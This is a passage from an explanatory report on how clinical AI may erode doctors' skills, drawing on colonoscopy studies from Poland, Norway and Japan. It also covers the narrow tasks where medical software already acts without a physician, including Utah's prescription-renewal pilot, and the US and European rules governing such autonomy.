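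The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The five women therefore account for about two-thirds of the overall drop. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest. Siddique infers that the best performers have the most to lose from AI. Budzyń and colleagues mention another possible explanation, regression to the mean. If a centre's high rate is partly luck, it will tend to fall next time with or without AI.

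Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in three months for reasons unrelated to AI. Osmani objects that three months is also very little time to lose a skill built over decades, and wonders whether the doctors had just changed their habits. According to the Czech news report *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* (Centrum.cz), study co-author Marcin Romańczyk has acknowledged that his team couldn't tell whether the doctors saw less or examined differently. The team also didn't check whether detection recovered. If AI did cause the drop, a change in attention seems more likely than a lost ability, and should be easier to reverse.

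In a published reply to letters about the study, three of its authors described it as hypothesis-generating and said that trials must establish whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly classes the result as a "signal", its term for a finding that rests on one study or a weak design.

### Norway and Japan

Two other studies found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms.

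| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53, no beginners |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443 | 5,013 | 4,712 |
| When endoscopists worked without AI | On days when it was off | Before using it and after giving it up | In rooms that didn't have it |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Inexperienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after. Neither change was significant | Did not decline over three years |

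The Norwegian figures count patients with at least one growth of 5 mm or more, because the national registry records size without laboratory confirmation that a growth is an adenoma. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of detection to 12% higher. That range is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the Polish one, but it is consistent with a smaller drop.

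Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be correct if any harmful effect of AI fades after endoscopists stop using it. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. It is also possible that AI never harmed detection in Poland.

The result for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors is harder to interpret. They did their last colonoscopies in the study on average nearly two years after their first, and most doctors at that stage improve with practice, so a stable rate could hide some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

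The Japanese study has a similar problem because it lasted three years. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that developers of the software co-wrote the study. Endoscopists in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter in *Endoscopy* suggests that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. But cancers are usually easy to see, so an unmeasured difference between the patients seems at least as likely an explanation.

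Budzyń and colleagues propose a randomised crossover trial, which could settle much of this. Some endoscopists would work for months with AI and then for months without it, and others would do the reverse. A change in the national screening programme would then affect both groups equally.

### How a skill could fade

The simplest mechanism is lack of practice. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, clinicians practise that part less and put more effort into other parts. An endoscopist with AI might scan each frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole lining and to decide what to do about each growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need when the software is absent or wrong.

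Clinicians may also lose useful feedback. A resident who commits to a diagnosis and then learns that she was wrong has found a gap in her knowledge. If the software gives its answer first, she may never find out what she would have diagnosed on her own. In Vaishya and Vaish (2026), *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, two orthopaedic surgeons describe a resident planning treatment for a complicated fracture. In the past she would have read the scans, proposed a plan and defended it to a senior surgeon. With software that classifies the fracture and recommends how to fix it, she could become good at checking answers without learning to work them out herself.

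Clinicians' attention can change much faster than their knowledge. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes a shorter distance across the screen and mistook normal lining for growths more often when AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov, who cite the experiment in a letter, suspect that users wait for the software's markings instead of searching systematically. Budzyń and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

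A change in attention fits a drop within three months better than forgetting does. But Troya and colleagues measured eye movements while the AI was on, and the Polish endoscopists did worse while it was off. Attention can explain the Polish result only if endoscopists still wait for the AI's marks when it is off, and neither study shows that they do.

### Doctors who have never worked without it

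Never-skilling may be more serious than deskilling, because a trainee has no earlier skill to recover. It is also harder to study. None of the colonoscopy studies followed people who had learned the procedure with AI from the start. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand.

Their results do show how never-skilling could go unnoticed. They found growths in 39.5% of patients with AI on, up from 31.9%, but showed no reliable sign of a gain once it was off. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, also found that AI helped junior endoscopists while they were using it. A supervisor who looked only at a trainee's results with AI could easily overestimate what the trainee can do alone.

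The closest controlled evidence about learning comes from outside medicine. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* describes an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who let AI write the code scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding than those who worked without it. People who asked the AI for explanations did better, but if participants chose how to use it, this may be because the keenest learners were the ones who asked.

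Zhou cites a study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity on an electroencephalogram than those who wrote without AI tools. The study measured effort during the task, so it is only weak evidence of what they could do afterwards. We can't tell from either experiment whether a medical student who looks up every diagnosis will be a worse doctor in ten years. But given the programming result, it seems unwise to assume that good work produced with AI is a sign of learning.

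There is even less evidence about mis-skilling. Researchers would have to test trainees without the software to see whether their errors resembled the software's. Serrated lesions would be a sensible place to look. These growths can also lead to cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas, and according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, AI helps less, or less consistently, in finding them. The Polish study didn't count them, and its researchers agree that the loss of skill could be greater for serrated lesions because finding them takes more concentration.

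### The comparison with pilots

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer than medicine has. Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study of airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation weakens manual flying skills. Vaishya and Vaish write that investigators have blamed some accidents partly on pilots who relied too much on automation or misunderstood what it was doing. The US Federal Aviation Administration tells airlines that pilots must keep up their manual skills and continually check whether the automation's output makes sense.

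Aviation shows that professionals can lose a skill they seldom use, and that an industry can require them to practise it. But it is a poor guide to how quickly doctors would lose their skills. Flying by hand depends heavily on coordination, and a pilot who drifts off course can see it on her instruments within seconds, whereas an endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Her skill may therefore decline without her noticing, and practice alone may do less to correct it.

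Clinical skill is also much broader than a pilot's. A simulator can reproduce the emergencies a particular aircraft is likely to have, but no simulator covers every disease that might bring someone to an emergency department. An endoscopist using AI might keep more of her skill than a pilot using autopilot does, because she still moves the camera and looks at every part of the bowel, whereas the pilot has handed over the flying.

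### Skills that technology made obsolete

Losing a skill does not always matter much. In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth asked Robert Wachter about the Polish result, and Wachter said the big question would be whether it matters. Physicians in the eighteenth century examined the heart and lungs without a stethoscope. Few physicians could do that well today, and few people would want them to spend years learning how.

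Surgeons had a similar argument about keyhole surgery. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic methods wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology has improved enough that surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

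Chehade's example is encouraging, but it is one surgeon's recollection and includes no figures on how patients fared in the meantime. It also covers only "many" complications, so someone still has to know how to open the abdomen. Keyhole surgeons replaced one difficult skill with another that they practised every day, whereas a doctor who approves an AI system's diagnoses may not be acquiring a comparable skill.

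In the Polish study, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is no better than the 28.4% they had found before they had it. If AI did weaken their unaided detection, the software made up for only part of the loss. These figures give little support to the argument that unaided detection doesn't matter as long as the software stays on.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. If the endoscopists in those trials were already used to AI, they might have done worse without it than doctors who had never had it. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, and replies that nobody can tell whether this happened without checking the design of each trial.

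### When the loss matters

In colonoscopy, AI outages alone are a fairly weak reason to worry about deskilling. Suppose AI raises adenoma detection by eight percentage points but is unavailable for one patient in 100, and that deskilled endoscopists do six points worse without it than they did before AI. Among 10,000 patients, about 790 more would have an adenoma found because of AI, and about six fewer because of deskilling. Outages are more dangerous in emergency work, where a few people might die if a hospital's systems failed for a day and its doctors could no longer recognise a heart attack on an ECG.

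Cases outside the system's range are a bigger problem, because the software still appears to work normally. Pedersen and colleagues point out that abnormal growths can look different in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and that the AI's training examples may not have prepared it to find them. These patients made up 13% of the Norwegian sample. An endoscopist who has learned to wait for the AI to mark growths could miss one in such a patient.

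Third, doctors need the skill to supervise the AI. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote a commentary on the Polish study, told Rosenbluth that AI differs from earlier technology because people must supervise it over the long term. Like any rule built from past cases, an algorithm can become less accurate over time, and doctors who have lost the ability to judge its output could take longer to notice.

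This need is greatest where there is no independent way to check the diagnosis. A hospital can check an ECG program against angiograms without anyone reading the tracings. But a missed adenoma never reaches the laboratory, and the first sign of trouble might be a cancer several years later. A hospital could ask a smaller group of endoscopists to work regularly without AI and use their results as a benchmark, so not every doctor would have to keep every skill.

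### Can AI teach as well as help?

The Japanese study provides the best evidence that working with AI can improve clinicians' own skill. Endoscopists who were good detectors before AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, while weaker ones neither improved nor declined. Perhaps the AI's markings showed the better endoscopists what they had been missing. But they might have improved over the three years anyway, and the Norwegian participants showed no lasting benefit.

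AI for colonoscopy wasn't designed to teach. It marks a spot without explaining why or showing the endoscopist whether she would have found it unaided. Software could do both. For example, it could record where she was looking and later show her the growths she noticed only after the AI marked them. Vaishya and Vaish agree that AI can help people learn by giving feedback and pointing out findings they have overlooked.

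### Remedies

Many of these writers recommend periods without AI. Siddique wants endoscopists to practise with it off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov want the same for trainees. No study described here has compared clinicians who had such periods with clinicians who didn't. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, periods without it don't protect a skill by themselves. They may need to be longer, or to include feedback on what the doctor missed.

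Vaishya and Vaish's main proposal is that a trainee make her own diagnosis and plan before seeing the AI's recommendation, then compare the two and say where the AI might be wrong. Researchers have tested how this order affects the accuracy of decisions, with discouraging results, but not how it affects skill. For a trainee, it may be worth losing a little accuracy if a senior doctor also checks the case. The method suits scans and written cases better than colonoscopy, where the AI marks the image while the doctor is still looking.

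In a simulation, an instructor can include rare diseases and AI mistakes, then reveal the right answer afterwards. Airlines rely on simulation for the same reasons. Vaishya and Vaish suggest exercises in which the AI and an expert disagree, but they offer no trial showing that surgeons who do them keep their judgement for longer. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest future research on explanations from the software and on "cognitive forcing", meaning techniques that make a person stop and think before accepting an answer.

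van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. This is cheap and would reveal a problem across a whole department, but it works poorly for individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one endoscopist, a hospital would need about 800 of her colonoscopies from each period. In the Polish study, the average endoscopist did about 40. A set of recorded examinations containing known growths could test her in an afternoon, although she might search more carefully during a test than she does on an ordinary working day.

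## Where does AI already act without a physician?

Regulators already allow software to give answers in a few narrow tasks without a clinician reviewing them first. How much the software decides on its own varies widely, and in at least one arrangement that news reports describe as autonomous, a physician was still approving every decision in August 2026.

### Eye screening for people with diabetes

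Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and people may lose sight before they notice a problem. Screening catches the damage early, but it usually requires a separate visit to an eye specialist, and many patients never go.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to read, the patient gets no result and needs new photographs or a specialist.

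*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten US primary care sites. An independent reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images, which matters because Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The system flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (90%). About a quarter of its referrals would have sent a patient to a specialist unnecessarily. The 25 people it missed would have gone home reassured for a year.

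The FDA excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, people who had had certain eye treatments, and pregnant women, whose disease can progress quickly. The software also doesn't screen for glaucoma, so a clear result doesn't replace a full eye examination.

A later randomised trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the system gets more people screened among 164 patients aged 8 to 21. All of those offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed screening within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. The benefit came from having the test in the same building on the same day, which even a more accurate specialist across town can't offer. Yet few clinics took it up at first. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption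 of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for this kind of test by mid-2023, although more than 30 million people in the US have diabetes.

### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays by itself. It reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reports the rest.

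*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested the software on past X-rays from 1,529 adults at four Danish hospitals, using the readings of chest imaging specialists as the correct answers. The software held back 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, and 99.8% of those with a critical finding. Because it was so cautious, it could sign off only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or about 8% of all the X-rays in the study. It would also have signed off 10 abnormal ones.

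The original radiology reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal X-rays. The radiologists didn't necessarily miss the rest, since a busy radiologist may leave out a trivial old scar that a study panel records. The saving would be larger in a general practice, where more of the X-rays are normal. But the Danish study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the software, and a European certificate doesn't show how many hospitals let it report alone.

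### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial instead used AI to score each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, which were most of them, and two read those scoring 10. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, no woman received a result from AI alone.

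Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening among nearly 106,000 randomly assigned women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that screening missed.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
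| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Finding more isn't automatically good, because screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also needs to be judged on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result meets the trial's stated aim of showing that screening with AI was not much worse, but it doesn't show that it was better.

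The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring mammograms, and radiologists could see the scores. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of dropping the second reader from the effect of helping the first, and it provides no direct evidence about dropping both readers.

### Insulin doses from a smart speaker

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) is the diabetes trial that Emanuel and his co-authors cite. It enrolled 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust one daily injection of long-acting insulin. Half of them used a smart speaker at home that asked about their blood sugar and last dose, then told them how much to inject next, following instructions that a clinician had set in advance. These patients reached their best insulin dose in a median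 of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients with usual care. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients with the speaker had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 with usual care.

The system acted autonomously, because the dose took effect without a clinician reviewing that day's reading. But it followed a schedule, and a clinician had already made the medical judgement behind that schedule. The comparison patients had to wait for contact with their clinic, so the trial shows the value of frequent adjustments. It does not show that software chooses doses better than a physician who sees the same numbers every day. Sixteen patients are also too few to measure safety, since a complication that affects one patient in ten would have nearly a one in five chance of not appearing in a group that small.

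This use predates the smart speaker version. In 2016, the FDA cleared Insulia, an app that adjusts long-acting insulin according to a clinician's plan.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah made an agreement with the company Doctronic, whose AI system questions patients with chronic conditions and decides whether to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, from Fierce Healthcare, reports that the program covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, adds that the program excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injected drugs, and that patients pay $4 per renewal.

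The software may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), it must check for side effects, allergies and interactions, and pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients must also see a physician, in person or by video, at regular intervals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to tell patients they are dealing with AI and to send the state monthly reports. Either side can end the agreement at any time, and patients keep their right to sue.

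Physicians are supposed to withdraw in stages. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits manager, the contract requires a physician to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after it is made, followed by a monthly review. However, Fierce Healthcare reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in the second stage. The first stage can't establish much about rare harms, because even if none of the 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

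The state published the first five months of results in May. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28. The reviewing physician approved about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. A second physician reviewed those and approved all but about two. Physicians judged about nine of the 28 escalations too cautious.

These results are encouraging but easy to overrate. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not easily notice a symptom it had not asked about. The combined approval rate of 97% counts a recommendation as sound if either of two physicians accepted it. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers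 agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, but two physicians can agree and both be wrong if they read the same incomplete history.

*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, recorded no serious safety incidents in about the first three months. It rated the risk from reported disagreements as no more than minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found weaknesses, which the state thinks are unlikely to harm typical users. The office also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefit.

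In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that the board had learned of it only after it went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because somebody has to reconsider the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Without that review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The state refused, saying that physicians were still approving everything. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

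Busy prescribers don't always do everything the board rightly says a renewal should involve. Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that renewals by email are unpaid work for already overloaded prescribers, and that many prescriptions for chronic disease change little over time. A patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking the medication. The software should therefore be compared with what patients get now, which the pilot hasn't yet done.

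According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Mello also worries that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures someone, and that a company may be able to change an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has already described one such change, telling Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would reduce unnecessary escalations, but the agreement rates from the first five months would no longer describe the system in use.

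According to its slides, the state has clarified the terms on liability, tightened the requirements on health records and removed one drug. In August 2026, seven months in, the pilot was still in its first stage. A physician was approving every renewal, so Doctronic's system remained decision support.

Utah has nonetheless approved more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three that the state announced on 5 October. August AI will handle renewals much as Doctronic does, Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor disorders, and Nolla Health will prescribe for acne. Nolla's software goes a step beyond renewal because no clinician has chosen the treatment beforehand. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), it can choose only among eight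 creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Physicians will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' within about a week, and at least 10% each month after that. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

### What the tasks have in common

| Task | What the software decides | When a mistake is likely to show | What happens in doubtful cases |
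|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | See a specialist or return in a year | At the next screening, or when sight fails | A specialist examines the eyes |
| Chest X-rays | Clearly normal or not | When the patient gets worse | A radiologist reads the X-ray |
| Mammograms | One reader or two | Within about two years | Two radiologists read it |
| Insulin | The next dose on a set schedule | Often the next morning | A clinician takes over |
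| Prescription renewals | Renew unchanged or escalate | Perhaps not until a check-up | A physician decides |

Each system answers a narrow question and provides a way to involve a clinician. In four of the five, erring on the side of caution does little harm because it only sends the patient or the image to a person. Insulin is different because too little and too much are both dangerous, but small, scheduled dose changes and daily glucose readings limit the harm.

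People often list quick feedback as another condition for autonomy, and only the insulin system clearly meets it. The eye screening and mammography systems instead had their errors measured thoroughly in advance, against an independent standard or with years of follow-up. That seems an acceptable substitute as long as somebody keeps checking. Prescription renewal currently has neither quick feedback nor thorough advance testing. Agreement with a reviewing physician doesn't establish an error rate, and a patient who stays on the wrong dose may produce no signal. Utah therefore has good reason to compare these patients' blood pressure, laboratory results and hospital visits with those of similar patients before physicians stop reviewing renewals.

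Google's eye-screening system in Thailand shows that AI can work badly in clinics even when its task is narrow and it refers patients to a clinician if it cannot grade their images. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using the system at 11 clinics. It was accurate in the laboratory, but it rejected 21% of the clinics' first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. This fallback was safe, but it put too great a burden on patients, who could face a long journey and lose a day's work. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

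Epic's original sepsis model also had a narrow task and alerted staff, but it was less accurate in outside tests than reported. An error rate is known only if someone has measured it in patients like those the software will be used on.

### What US federal rules allow

A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from FDA regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, let her independently review the basis for its advice, and not analyse medical images. The agency's January 2026 guidance keeps this distinction, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but relaxes some details. For instance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules merely because a program offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. Software that acts without a professional can't use the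 exemption, because nobody is there to review its reasoning. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to keep a clinician in the process, even if her review is cursory.

The August 2026 discussion paper, which grades devices by their autonomy and by the harm a wrong output would do, also considers having the FDA assess them somewhat as medical boards assess physicians. Examiners test a young doctor's knowledge and reasoning rather than every case she might meet, and senior doctors then watch her work. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a software equivalent in which developers would first run the device on standard test cases, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. They might use actors as patients, for example, or run the software alongside real care without anyone acting on its answers.

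The second step is essential because software can do well on written cases but much worse when members of the public use it, as the LLMs in the Oxford trial did. The analogy with physicians is also weak in places. A doctor who passes a hard examination can usually handle easier related cases, but a language model may not. An update can also change a model overnight in every clinic that uses it, so a pass would need to expire with each important change. Lenz similarly criticises the paper for not explaining how developers should set requirements for a device whose answers vary.

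The FDA is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz reports that the agency has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The idea suits insulin dosing, where problems show quickly, but is a poor fit for cancer screening, where monitoring might take two years to reveal problems that a trial could have found before the device went on sale.

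A chatbot may begin a conversation with general information and end it by telling a patient what to do. Crowell notes that the agency doubts whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes such advice any less directive. That doubt seems right, since patients often turn to a chatbot because they can't reach a doctor.

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, counts more than 500 comments and describes their advice as conflicting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading devices on both scales but wants the scales refined, and it warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include companies that make these devices. The AMA also wants oversight in proportion to risk, but the two bodies may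 well disagree about which tasks are risky.

Present law may not allow any of this. The FDA says the paper doesn't address whether the agency already has the necessary powers, and according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Congress would almost certainly have to change the statute. Formal guidance is still to come. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

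Utah's pilot involves two authorities, since states license the people who practise medicine and the FDA regulates devices. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements but cannot waive federal ones. The pilot can proceed because the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Yet Crowell gives prescribing medication as an example of the fully autonomous functions in the FDA's own discussion paper, so the agency may find it hard to avoid intervening if Doctronic's physicians do step back.

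### Human oversight in Europe and in US states

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require a physician to approve each result, so software that signs off normal X-rays could comply if a radiologist monitors it and can switch it off.

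The duty isn't in force yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

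Other European rules already apply. Data protection law generally gives people a right not to face significant decisions made solely by a machine, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Radiation safety law makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical exposure, including evaluating the result. A hospital that wants software to report X-rays on its own therefore has to show how a practitioner still carries that responsibility, and a European certificate for the software isn't enough to show this.

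Some American states require a human to make the decision. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, describes an Illinois act of August 2025 as one of the first to explicitly prohibit AI in therapeutic decisions about mental health. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for administrative work. The ban prevents a chatbot acting as a therapist from mishandling a suicidal patient, but it also rules out careful trials of the kind Utah is attempting, and it doesn't provide therapists for people who lack them.

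Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software alone refuse or delay treatment as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. Insurers can still automate approvals, where a mistake is more likely to cost them money than to deprive a patient of care.
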